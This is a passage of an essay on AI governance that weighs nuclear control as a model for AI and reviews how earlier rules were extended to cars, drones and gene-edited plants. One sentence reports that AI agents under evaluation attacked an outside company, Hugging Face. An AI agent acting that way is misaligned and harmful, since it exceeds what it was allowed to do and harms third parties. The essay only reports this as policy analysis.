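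Other people look to nuclear weapons for an institution to copy. A few days after the Senate hearing, Altman and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which called for "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far beyond human ability. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect and audit systems, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how developers deployed them. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then require it. Projects below the threshold would be exempt from such rules.

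The real IAEA does much less than the authority OpenAI proposed. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) explains that IAEA inspectors visit civilian facilities to make sure that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material to build them. The agency doesn't decide how many bombs the United States or Russia may have. An AI agency modeled on it would mostly inspect countries that are behind, whereas OpenAI's proposed authority would start with whoever is ahead.

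Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, told the news agency RIA Novosti in July 2026 that he opposed global control of AI. In October Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru that a similar agency for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

Nuclear weapons can also serve as a warning. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) begins with Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons of TNT and got 15. The bomb contained lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers had wrongly assumed that only the lithium-6 would add to the explosion. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and killed some of them, though the number of deaths is disputed.

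Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, concludes that outstanding scientists can miss a deadly possibility in nature, and worries that superhuman AI will uncover such possibilities much faster. In 1946 physicists had also studied whether a thermonuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. Nielsen is glad that their mistake was about the lithium and not the atmosphere.

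One surprising test shows that experts can be badly wrong about something they built themselves, though not how often this happens. The lesson applies to AI even if AI has little else in common with bombs, as long as the makers of an AI system can't foresee everything it will do.

### How nuclear control works

Natural uranium won't explode because less than 1 percent of it is uranium-235, the form that bomb makers need. They have to raise that share in an enrichment plant, usually with thousands of centrifuges. Most power stations use fuel with about 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while a bomb typically needs more than 90 percent. Bomb makers can also use plutonium, which forms inside reactors, but they have to separate it from the used fuel.

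Getting the material for a nuclear bomb is much harder than designing one. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, once spoke of a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. Taylor's published comments prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs, but such designs can't be built without uranium or plutonium.

Inspectors therefore track the material. Their unit is the *significant quantity*, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium, according to a Peace Research Center Prague policy brief (PRCP 2024). A country declares what it has, and the inspectors check that nothing is missing. They can also discover secret work, because these materials leave distinctive traces that instruments can measure in tiny amounts. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial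 intelligence* accepts that this system provides confidence that countries aren't diverting the material under inspection.

Nuclear tests are hard to hide too, because distant instruments can detect the shaking from the explosion. But a country can build a simple bomb without a test. The Americans dropped the Hiroshima bomb without having tested the design in an explosion.

Governments own the weapons, so there are few parties to negotiate with. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from five recognized nuclear powers to negotiate about disarmament. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union both expected a wave of new nuclear states and worked together to prevent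 it.

The nuclear powers rely on mutual vulnerability, not the NPT, to deter each other from using the bombs they have. Each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack, so neither can expect to win by striking first. In a study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and co-authors argue that the superpowers could agree on the NPT only after they had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

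"Nuclear control" can mean a rule about materials that keeps countries from getting bombs, or a balance of threats that discourages countries with bombs from using them. An IAEA for AI would copy only the rule about materials.

### The record behind "we controlled it"

The first attempt at nuclear control failed. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, countries would have handed nuclear technology to an international organization that controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. According to Boudreaux, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance and rejected it. Soviet spies had already stolen secrets from the American bomb project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

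Britain, France and China also tested bombs before the NPT existed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built weapons, though Israel has never confirmed this. North Korea joined, announced that it was leaving, and then tested a bomb.

Nuclear weapons spread less than many people feared. In the early 1960s the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, listed eight countries that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually did, though South Africa later dismantled its bombs. Pakistan and North Korea, which weren't on the list, also acquired nuclear weapons.

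This record is better than the forecast, but it doesn't show how much of the restraint came from the treaty. American military protection gave Germany and Japan less reason to build bombs. Other countries may have joined the treaty because they didn't want nuclear weapons anyway.

The inspectors' record is also mixed. Afina and Lewis call it extraordinarily successful except in Iraq, where the IAEA missed a secret program in the late 1980s. They also say the agency helped to reverse violations everywhere but North Korea, and in 2023 they counted Iran as a success so far. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow two years later. Inspectors can discover that a country is breaking the rules, but they can't make it stop or make its enemies trust the inspections.

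### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

People who say that we controlled nuclear weapons often mean that nobody has used one in war since August 1945. Nielsen thinks they are mistaking a pause in the use of these weapons for the end of their use. He says two men each stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to launch a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov decided that a Soviet warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

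Nielsen may be giving the officers slightly too much credit. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the alarm, and one torpedo might not have led to all-out war. But no legislator would want to copy a system that depended on one officer staying calm.

Many years can pass without a nuclear war even if the risk is fairly high. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of getting through 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

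| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 4% | 4% |

The record is good evidence against a yearly risk of 4 percent, but it fits a risk of 1 percent quite well. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 63 percent.

Nielsen asks whether we will go another 81 years, or another thousand. Under the assumptions behind Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that *n* good years in a row will be followed by *m* more is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1). For another 81 years that is 82/163, or about 50 percent, and for another thousand it is 82/1,082, or about 8 percent. The assumptions are crude, because they treat 1962 and 1995 as equally dangerous, but the calculation shows that 81 good years give little assurance about the future.

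The record is also biased, because people can look back on it only if they survived. If 100 worlds each had a 2 percent annual risk of a nuclear war that kills everyone, about 19 would be left after 81 years, and people in all 19 could truthfully say they had never had such a war. So could people in a much safer world. The bias is smaller if most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record the failure, but we still have only one history to learn from. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the early attempts at nuclear control, warn about both the single case and biases in the historical record.

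Near misses are more informative than the absence of nuclear war because historians can study how each one happened and what kept it from leading to war. They are less reassuring, but more useful to someone designing safeguards for AI.

### Chips instead of uranium

Even if nuclear control had worked perfectly, the same approach would suit AI only if AI shared the features that made it work. Whether it shares them is the second of the six questions to ask before borrowing a rule, and the answer varies a lot by feature.

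| What nuclear control relies on | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, at present |
| Detectable traces | Radiation and the shock of a test | Chip sales and electricity use |
| Difficulty of copying | Every bomb needs new material | Anyone with the files can copy a model |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies |
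| Separation of civilian and military use | Fairly clear | Hardly any |
| Agreement about the danger | Broad | Weak |

Chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. AI Frontiers argues against the nuclear comparison but accepts that chip production is highly concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC dominates manufacturing of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. NVIDIA dominates chip design. Governments can make it harder for other countries to train the largest models by restricting exports of these chips and machines.

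The article gives several reasons why this may not last. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced NVIDIA chips into China despite export controls. The controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips. And better algorithms can partly make up for worse or fewer chips, while no similar improvement in software can reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs.

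The same problem makes it hard to set a limit. Inspectors can look for the same 25 kilograms of uranium-235 every year, while PRCP expects a significant quantity of computing power to be "a moving target". Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a dangerous model every year. After five years, a developer would need only 1/32 as much, as if the uranium needed for a bomb had fallen from 25 kilograms to less than 800 grams.

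Chips also don't give off radiation, so they are harder to find than nuclear material. Sastry and co-authors, who support controls on computing power, concede this in a paper that Hatz discusses. They want to borrow the general idea of controlling an input, but they don't expect the details of nuclear inspections to work for chips.

### A model is easier to copy than a bomb

Chip controls mainly affect training, which produces a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The weights are files, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that it is relatively easy to notice when a country ships reactors, fuel or centrifuges to another. People can share a model that is free to download without shipping anything.

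Safeguards inside the model don't solve this, because people can remove them. Nielsen describes a study in which a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained an openly available language model for a few hundred dollars and made it much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. A country that receives a locked bomb may also be able to break the lock, but it gets only one bomb that way, while a person who removes a model's safeguards can give the altered version to everybody.

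China's proposed AI export controls show where a tool borrowed from nuclear policy stops working. On October 16, 2026, the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers. The draft also does not cover access to models through websites and apps.

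The exemption may have a commercial purpose, since Chinese companies publish many models and want people to use them. But a stricter government would face the same difficulty, because an export license can't recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded. Nuclear export controls can still work after someone publishes a bomb design because the reader still needs uranium, whereas the published files of an AI model can be the finished product.

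METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that AI agents OpenAI was evaluating had attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Nuclear material does not behave in any comparable way.

### Companies, customers and rivals

Companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, according to Klyman and Piliero, while governments built two. A government that signs an AI treaty would therefore mostly be making promises about what private companies will do. This could still work, because governments routinely license private companies. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for their companies' activities in space. A country that was responsible for disasters caused by its AI companies would have more reason to supervise them.

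AI's wide civilian use is a bigger difficulty. The NPT could offer countries reactors in return for giving up bombs. Klyman and Piliero argue that a hard line separates the two, since a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium. They see no such line for AI, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less sharp than some arguments suggest. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, which is why other countries worried so much about Iran's. But an inspector can measure whether uranium is 4 percent or 90 percent enriched, while no similar measurement of an AI model that can explain how poisons work would show what its users will do with the explanation.

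Countries would also give up more by accepting limits on AI. A country can give up nuclear weapons and still have modern hospitals, factories and offices. AI Frontiers adds that even an old, crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position in the world, while AI becomes useful gradually as it improves. A government that agrees to stay slightly behind in AI may therefore lose a little in every industry, and will struggle to identify the point at which its AI is equivalent to a bomb.

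Countries don't agree about the danger either. In June 2023 Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies thought nobody had established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. These judgments are several years old. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) puts more of the blame on incentives. It argues that governments have foresight, but the current political economy of AI makes coordination close to impossible. It advises them to prepare now for a crisis caused by AI, so they can make progress on coordination afterward.

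The response to Hiroshima suggests that a crisis may get governments to negotiate without getting them to agree. Röhrlich considers it too simple to say, as the usual story does, that the horror of the bomb convinced world leaders that they had to stop its spread. The dates support that doubt, since four more countries tested bombs in the 19 years after Hiroshima and the NPT came only after 23 years. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the bomb made leaders willing to discuss bold plans from roughly 1944 to 1951, but none of those plans succeeded.

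### Could inspectors verify a limit on AI?

In a 2023 study of nuclear arms control that Hatz reviews, Baker is more optimistic than the critics. Baker argues that verifying AI treaties could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled. Inspectors would have to concentrate on things they can check, such as chips, and governments would have to develop the methods and institutions in advance.

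Suppose a country has 2 million advanced chips and promises not to train models above a certain size. If a forbidden model needs 100,000 chips, a secret project has to hide 5 percent of the country's total. Auditors who compare the manufacturers' sales records with the chips in each data center have a good chance of noticing that many missing chips. If better algorithms reduce the requirement to 1,000 chips, the project has to hide only 0.05 percent, and the auditors could easily attribute the discrepancy to broken chips or bad bookkeeping.

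Chip controls could therefore make verification manageable for the largest training projects while those projects still need a great many chips. They would do much less about smaller models, and nothing about copies of a model that is already public. Baker and the critics disagree partly because the critics usually ask whether governments can stop AI from spreading, while Baker asks whether countries can check each other's compliance with a treaty.

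Hickey's 2024 study, which Hatz also reviews, draws a similar lesson from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Verification is easier when inspectors can tell permitted items from forbidden ones. Hickey therefore recommends making civilian and military AI systems, or permitted and restricted ones, easier to tell apart. Developers might do this for some military systems, but it is harder for a general model that can do both civilian and military work.

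Another article in AI Frontiers suggests that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. An auditor who can read a company's plans and interview its staff may discover things that counting its chips would miss. But the companies would have to show their most valuable secrets to a rival country's auditors, and the American government rejected inspections of biological laboratories partly to protect its companies' secrets.

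### The other nuclear precedent

People who choose "nuclear" as the reference class still have to choose between bombs and power stations. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the record of Altman's testimony, contains both comparisons. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. In his opening statement, Altman hoped for "a printing press moment". Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI developers to people who need a license before they can build a nuclear power plant. When Senator Peter Welch made the same comparison, Altman called it "a great analogy".

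Altman also told the senators that AI was not like social media and needed a different response. He may well have been right each time, since he used the printing press to express hope about AI's benefits and the reactor to argue for licenses. But his answers show how easily a speaker can switch between reference classes in one morning.

People who want less regulation also like to cite the nuclear power station. Scott Alexander's *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on the activists of the 1970s and 1980s who were sure they were saving the world from nuclear power. Aaronson argues that they made reactors slow and expensive to build, which kept countries dependent on fossil fuels and helped cause climate change. He suggests that frightened people could do similar harm by regulating AI.

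Alexander accepts Aaronson's point about reactors, although regulation is probably not the whole explanation for the decline of nuclear power in the West, where governments also lost interest and suppliers lost the necessary skills. His first reply is that people are allowed to use the inside view. If Osama bin Laden opened a laboratory to make a supervirus, people could intervene even though overcautious regulation has usually killed more people than scientific progress has. Similarly, Alexander says, a company doesn't deserve a free pass just because it can put its work in a reference class that is usually good.

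Alexander realizes that opponents of every technology may think theirs is the exception, so he offers a second reply based on a rule for gamblers. Suppose you can guess a coin flip correctly 75 percent of the time, and each correct guess doubles your bet. Betting everything every time gives you the highest average winnings, but after five flips there is a 76 percent chance that you are broke. The *Kelly criterion*, a formula for how much to bet, tells you to bet half your money each time.

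Alexander considers technology an excellent bet, but not one to stake everything on. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, some die in accidents and the rest benefit. If each of the ten instead has an even chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all is 1 in 1,024.

This is a good reason not to apply the record of reactors to a technology whose first failure could leave no chance to recover, but it doesn't show that AI is such a technology. A reader who expects AI accidents to be local and repairable can accept all of Alexander's arithmetic and still agree with Aaronson.

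### What the comparison can do without close similarity

Hatz argues that critics who list differences between AI and nuclear weapons overlook much of the comparison's purpose. A government that wants to copy a nuclear policy needs the two technologies to be closely similar. But Hatz finds that researchers also use the comparison as a source of concepts, warnings and bolder options, which require only a little similarity.

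Researchers have borrowed the concept of an arms race to describe competition over AI more exactly, and most conclude that the competition as a whole isn't an arms race because AI is much more than a weapon. Hendrycks and co-authors adapted the idea of mutual vulnerability into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal that countries could deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI by being able to sabotage each other's projects. Stafford and co-authors combined models of arms races with models of companies racing for a patent, and found that investing in safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

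Concepts like these can be useful even when the technologies differ, but users still have to check the assumptions. A country with missile submarines can threaten retaliation without knowing exactly what its rival is building, whereas a country trying to sabotage a rival's AI project has to find out about the project in time.

The warnings have a firmer basis. Boudreaux infers from the Baruch Plan that countries will reject an AI agreement that locks in a rival's lead. Ord studied the secrecy around the American bomb project and doubts that AI developers could leave safety work until just before they build very powerful systems. If even wartime Los Alamos couldn't keep its secrets, rivals will probably stay close behind and leave little time for that work.

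Both warnings can apply to AI even if it doesn't resemble uranium. The Soviet Union distrusted a plan that favored its rival, and spies copied secret documents. Governments can still distrust each other, and people can still steal secrets. But each warning comes from only one case, so we can't tell from it how common such failures are.

Early nuclear history also widens the range of options that people will discuss. Emery-Xu and co-authors revive the idea of international control from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American proposal that preceded the Baruch Plan. They also propose "NPT+", which would limit the spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share its benefits. A bold proposal is harder to dismiss as unthinkable when serious people once made a similar one. But a precedent can also make a bad idea respectable, and the Baruch Plan's failure is at least as relevant as the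 fact that it was proposed.

A weakness of Hatz's defense is that almost any finding would count in the comparison's favor. Hatz treats the discovery that a nuclear policy won't work for AI as a valuable lesson, and the discovery that one will work is obviously a lesson too. The selection of works also favored the comparison, because Hatz left out those that didn't engage closely with a nuclear case or didn't make recommendations about AI. A researcher who decided that nuclear history had no useful lessons and turned to something else would be missing from the 43.

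AI Frontiers argues that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical schemes, such as standards like those for aviation and telecommunications. Afina and Lewis would rather adapt the US Food and Drug Administration's process for approving medicines, and use the UN's climate panel as the model for an international body that gathers evidence.

### Parts of the precedent worth keeping

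The long peace since 1945 is poor evidence that governments will control AI, and the IAEA is a poor template for an agency to inspect the leading developers and restrict what they deploy. Several smaller parts of the nuclear record are better precedents.

Nuclear history does show that bitter rivals can cooperate when both gain. During the Cold War, American experts shared technology with the Soviet Union for *permissive action links*, electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Each country was safer if the other's weapons were locked. Klyman and Piliero suggest that the United States and China share AI safety technology in the same way. In another study that Hatz reviews, Ding found that such sharing takes considerable trust when the technology is complex, because explaining how it works can reveal sensitive information.

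Klyman and Piliero also recommend agreements about behavior, which don't require anyone to prevent AI from spreading. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of dangerous maneuvers at sea without giving up their navies. Countries could similarly notify each other of serious AI incidents or the start of large training projects. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* also draws on arms control for warnings about unrestrained competition and for norms such as the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

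The safety rules for nuclear power stations may be the easiest part to borrow. Many of them apply to organizations, so it matters less that AI is software. One requires operators to show that certain risks are below a set limit before they go ahead. Others require them to report accidents and near misses, or to carry insurance. Hatz found researchers fairly optimistic about applying such rules to AI within individual countries. A regulator can require an AI company to report near misses just as it can a power company, although the AI company may find it harder to prove that a risk is below the limit.

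Controls on chips can be useful too, as long as governments don't expect them to last like controls on uranium. AI Frontiers describes export controls as giving a country time before competitors catch up, so a government that imposes them also has to decide how to use that time. It could train inspectors, negotiate with rivals, or help hospitals and power companies prepare for attacks by people using models that nobody can withdraw.

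## What happened when existing rules were extended to new technologies

Nobody knows yet how well controls modeled on nuclear inspections would work on AI. Older attempts to extend an existing rule to a new invention have had more time to produce results. The results of five of them, involving cars, drones, gene-edited plants, the internet and refrigerants, differed widely.

### Motor cars under the Locomotive Acts

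In the 1860s, the heaviest machines on British roads were traction engines, steam locomotives that ran without rails and hauled farm machinery and other loads. They damaged roads and bridges and frightened horses, so the Locomotives Act of 1865 limited them to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn people with horses. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag but still required someone to walk 20 yards ahead.

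The Acts applied to locomotives powered by steam or anything else except animals, so they covered vehicles nobody had built yet. In 1881, in *Parkyns v. Preist*, judges held that a tricycle with a small steam engine was a locomotive, even though its rider could also pedal it. The same definition covered the first gasoline and electric cars.

Some of the reasons for the rule did apply to cars. A noisy car could frighten a horse, and in the 1890s nearly all other traffic was horse-drawn. But a car weighed far less than a traction engine, so it did much less damage to roads and bridges.

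The rule also took away a car's main advantage, its speed. *The Autocar 1896/08/29*, Grace's Guide's list of the contents of one issue of a motoring magazine, includes an article about four Daimler officials who set out to drive from Coventry to Banbury and back on a Sunday. The round trip is more than 50 miles and would have taken over 12 hours at the legal speed, so they presumably broke the law. The same issue reported that Walter Bersey, an electrical engineer, had received a summons for driving a motor car in Parliament Square.

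By then the UK Parliament had already passed the *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, though it didn't take effect until November. The Act lifted the old restrictions from any vehicle that weighed less than three tons empty, pulled no more than one other vehicle (with a combined weight of no more than four tons), and gave off no smoke or visible vapor except temporarily or by accident.

The conditions on weight and vapor match the reasons for the old rule, since heavy vehicles break up roads and clouds of steam frighten horses. Parliament kept cars in the category as "light locomotives" and exempted them because they lacked the features that had made traction engines a problem, so it didn't have to decide whether a car was really a locomotive. A six-ton gasoline tractor stayed under the old restrictions, but a small steam car could be exempt if its maker had controlled the vapor.

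The Act also classed light locomotives as carriages, so the existing law on carriages applied to them. That law was written for vehicles that could go no faster than a horse, so the Act added a speed limit of 14 miles an hour. In 1903 Parliament raised the limit to 20 and required drivers to have licenses, but it didn't make new drivers pass a test until the 1930s. About 7,300 people died on British roads in 1930. The traction-engine rule had been much too strict for cars, but Parliament took decades to write a good replacement.

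Some magistrates were also slow to accept the exemption. By 1909 "light locomotives" included trucks of up to five tons, which the trade called heavy motorcars. Commercial Motor's *The Law of Heavy Motorcars* describes how magistrates convicted a Mr. Nicholl of driving one without three men in attendance. It explains why the old rule didn't apply to such vehicles and recommends telling magistrates about his case.

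### Drones as aircraft

On October 17, 2011, Raphael Pirker flew a remote-controlled plane around the University of Virginia to film the campus for pay. The plane weighed less than five pounds, and the model sold for $130. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Pirker flew it under a crane, through a tunnel with moving vehicles, and straight at a person on a sidewalk, who had to dodge. The agency demanded a $10,000 penalty under a rule that forbids people to "operate an aircraft in a careless or reckless manner".

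Pirker appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reviews FAA penalties, arguing that the plane wasn't legally an aircraft. In March 2014 an NTSB judge, Patrick Geraghty, agreed.

The FAA defines an aircraft as a device used or intended for flight in the air. In the NTSB case *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), Judge Geraghty wrote in his order that anyone who took this literally would have to regulate the "operator" of a paper airplane. The FAA had never taken it literally. It hadn't required registration or airworthiness certificates for model aircraft, and in 1981 it had asked hobbyists to follow its safety guidelines voluntarily. Geraghty thought this request made no sense if hobbyists were already bound by rules.

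In 2007 the FAA had announced that a model aircraft flown for business was an "unmanned aircraft system" and needed special certification. But it had published this as a statement of policy, without following the procedure for making a binding rule. Geraghty concluded that no enforceable rule applied to Pirker's flight and dismissed the case.

The full board reversed this decision in November, in an opinion also called *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014). It relied on the wording of the definitions, which it admitted were "as broad as they are clear". They contain no exception for models and don't require anyone to be on board. In 1958 Congress had even defined aircraft to include flying devices "hereafter invented". The board also pointed out that the FAA's rules for kites and unmanned balloons call them aircraft. The FAA may have chosen not to prosecute hobbyists, but it hadn't given up the power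 to do so.

In *McBoyle*, the case of the stolen airplane, the Supreme Court had asked what people picture when they hear the word "vehicle". The NTSB gave little weight to what people picture and applied the written definition. It did not answer the objection about paper airplanes, but the rule against recklessness largely resolves it, because a person can hardly endanger anyone's life with a paper airplane.

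The board sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had been reckless. He settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting he had broken the law.

The rule against reckless flying suited drones fairly well. It exists because a badly flown machine can hurt people, and a drone can do that, though less seriously than an airliner. But if a drone is an aircraft, many other aviation rules also apply to it, and those were written for machines with a pilot on board.

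The FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2014) shows how extending existing aviation rules to drones affected Astraeus Aerial, a company that wanted to film on closed movie sets with an eight-rotor drone weighing under 55 pounds.

| Rule for aircraft | What it assumes | Difficulty for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a flight manual in the aircraft | A pilot on board can read it | The pilot is on the ground |
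| Display the airworthiness certificate at the entrance to the cabin or cockpit | Passengers or crew will see it as they enter | There is no entrance |
| Have dual controls for flying lessons | Teacher and student both sit in the aircraft | Both stand on the ground |
| By day, carry enough fuel for 30 minutes beyond the planned landing place | The pilot may have to fly on and land elsewhere | The reserve would leave about 10 minutes for each flight |
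| Stay 1,000 feet above obstacles in crowded areas | Distance protects people on the ground | The camera has to be close to the actors |

The fuel rule makes sense for an airplane because a pilot who finds fog at the airport has to fly somewhere else, and everyone on board may die if the fuel runs out first. A drone on a movie set can land within seconds on a spot the crew has already cleared. Astraeus proposed ending each flight after 30 minutes or when the battery was down to 25 percent, whichever came first.

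The FAA also compared the drone with the helicopters that film companies already used. A helicopter can weigh 6,000 pounds or more, and it carries fuel and people. The drone carried neither, so it would be less dangerous in a crash even without an airworthiness certificate. This comparison is better than a general claim that drones are safe, because both aircraft do the same job and the differences cited affect how much harm a crash does.

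Pilot licenses were harder to agree on. The law required a commercial license for paid flights, and the Air Line Pilots Association wanted the FAA to insist on one. Astraeus answered that very few commercial pilots could fly these drones, and that skill with a helicopter didn't show that someone could fly a drone safely. The FAA found that the private and commercial licenses covered the same basic knowledge and accepted a private license, so drone pilots still had to learn to fly a plane even though they wouldn't fly one at work.

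The FAA received 86 comments on the request. Several people argued that it should write a general rule instead of granting exemptions. The agency replied that it was working on one, and that Congress had authorized it to allow limited flights until the rule was ready. It later granted thousands of exemptions.

The FAA's general rule, *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), took effect on August 29, 2016. According to *FAA Issues Major New Rules Permitting Commercial Use of Drones* (2016), an alert from the law firm Cozen O'Connor, it generally replaces the older airworthiness, pilot and operating rules for small drones. Drone pilots now take a written test on subjects such as airspace and weather, and don't have to learn to fly a plane.

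JD Supra (2016) noted that the FAA's new drone rule largely followed the conditions the agency had attached to its exemptions. The exemptions had let the agency try out those conditions on real flights before applying them to everyone. Drones are still aircraft under American law, but they no longer have to follow rules written for aircraft with a pilot on board.

### Gene-edited plants as genetically modified organisms

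A 2001 European Union (EU) directive defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one whose genetic material has changed in a way that doesn't occur naturally through mating or recombination. The central members of this category are *transgenic* plants, which contain genes from species they couldn't breed with. One example is corn with a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to insects. To sell such a plant in the EU, a company must get an authorization, which requires a risk assessment, and must label and trace its products.

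The directive exempts plants bred by *mutagenesis*, or deliberately causing mutations. For decades, breeders have used radiation or chemicals to change the DNA of seeds at random and kept the few plants that turned out useful. After 2001, scientists developed gene editing, which lets them change DNA at a chosen place. Gene editing can also cause a mutation without adding a foreign gene, so companies could argue that the exemption covered it.

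A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, and several other groups disagreed. They were particularly worried about plants bred to survive weedkillers. France's highest administrative court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the EU, which ruled on July 25, 2018, in case C-528/16. The Court reasoned as follows:

1. Mutagenesis changes genetic material in a way that doesn't occur naturally, so it produces GMOs, even when breeders use the old methods.
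2. According to the directive's preamble, the exemption is for methods that breeders have conventionally used in a number of applications and that have a long safety record.
3. The new methods have no such record. Their risks might prove similar to those of transgenic plants, because they can produce the same effects and yield new varieties much faster.
4. Exempting them would therefore defeat the directive's purpose of preventing harm to people and the environment.

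The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Michal Bobek, had instead read the exemption as covering new methods of mutagenesis as well as old ones.

The ruling angered many scientists. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist who had a gene-edited cabbage in his garden. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," he said, and wondered whether he had to remove the cabbage.

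The joke works against anyone who thinks the ruling showed that the cabbage was dangerous, but not against the ruling itself. The Court decided only what the directive required, much as a judge might apply Hart's ban on vehicles to a harmless memorial truck. Its main reason was that the method lacked a safety record, which is a matter of how much people know about the method rather than what is in a particular cabbage.

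Whether the reason for the old rule also applied to gene-edited plants therefore depends on what that reason was. If the reason was that plants contained foreign genes, it didn't apply to Jansson's cabbage, which had none. If the reason was that people had little experience with the methods used, it did apply to the cabbage in 2018, but it will apply less to such plants as people gain experience.

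Regulators also had no reliable point at which to enforce the rule. A laboratory can usually recognize a transgenic plant by its foreign DNA. But some gene edits are identical to natural mutations or to changes from ordinary breeding, so no laboratory test can distinguish them.

Suppose an importer brings in wheat in which one letter of the DNA differs from the usual sequence. An inspector can find the change but can't tell whether it arose naturally, from a breeder's use of radiation or from gene editing. The importer would need an authorization only if it came from gene editing. The inspector could ask for the breeder's records, but they are of little use if the breeder is trying to evade the rule.

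In 2021 a European Commission study concluded that the GMO law was unfit for many plants made with new genomic techniques, with requirements that were difficult to enforce and, for some of the plants, disproportionate or inadequate. The Commission proposed a new law in 2023, and the EU adopted it on June 17, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides the plants into two categories.

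Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The criteria limit the size and number of genetic changes, and plants with more copies of their genome may have more changes. Once the authorities verify that a plant qualifies, the GMO law no longer applies to it. The law still applies to Category 2 plants, which have more complex changes. It also still applies in full to transgenic plants, and to gene-edited animals and microorganisms, because scientists know less about those.

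The European Parliament described this as a shift toward regulating plants by their final genetic makeup instead of by how breeders made them, in a statement in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The shift answers Jansson's complaint because two identical cabbages can now be regulated the same way.

The new regulation makes an exception for plants bred to tolerate weedkillers by always putting them in category 2. Careless use of such plants can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying, but the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that this can happen "regardless of the breeding technique". A conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance doesn't need a GMO authorization, so for this trait the EU still treats equally risky plants differently because of how they were bred.

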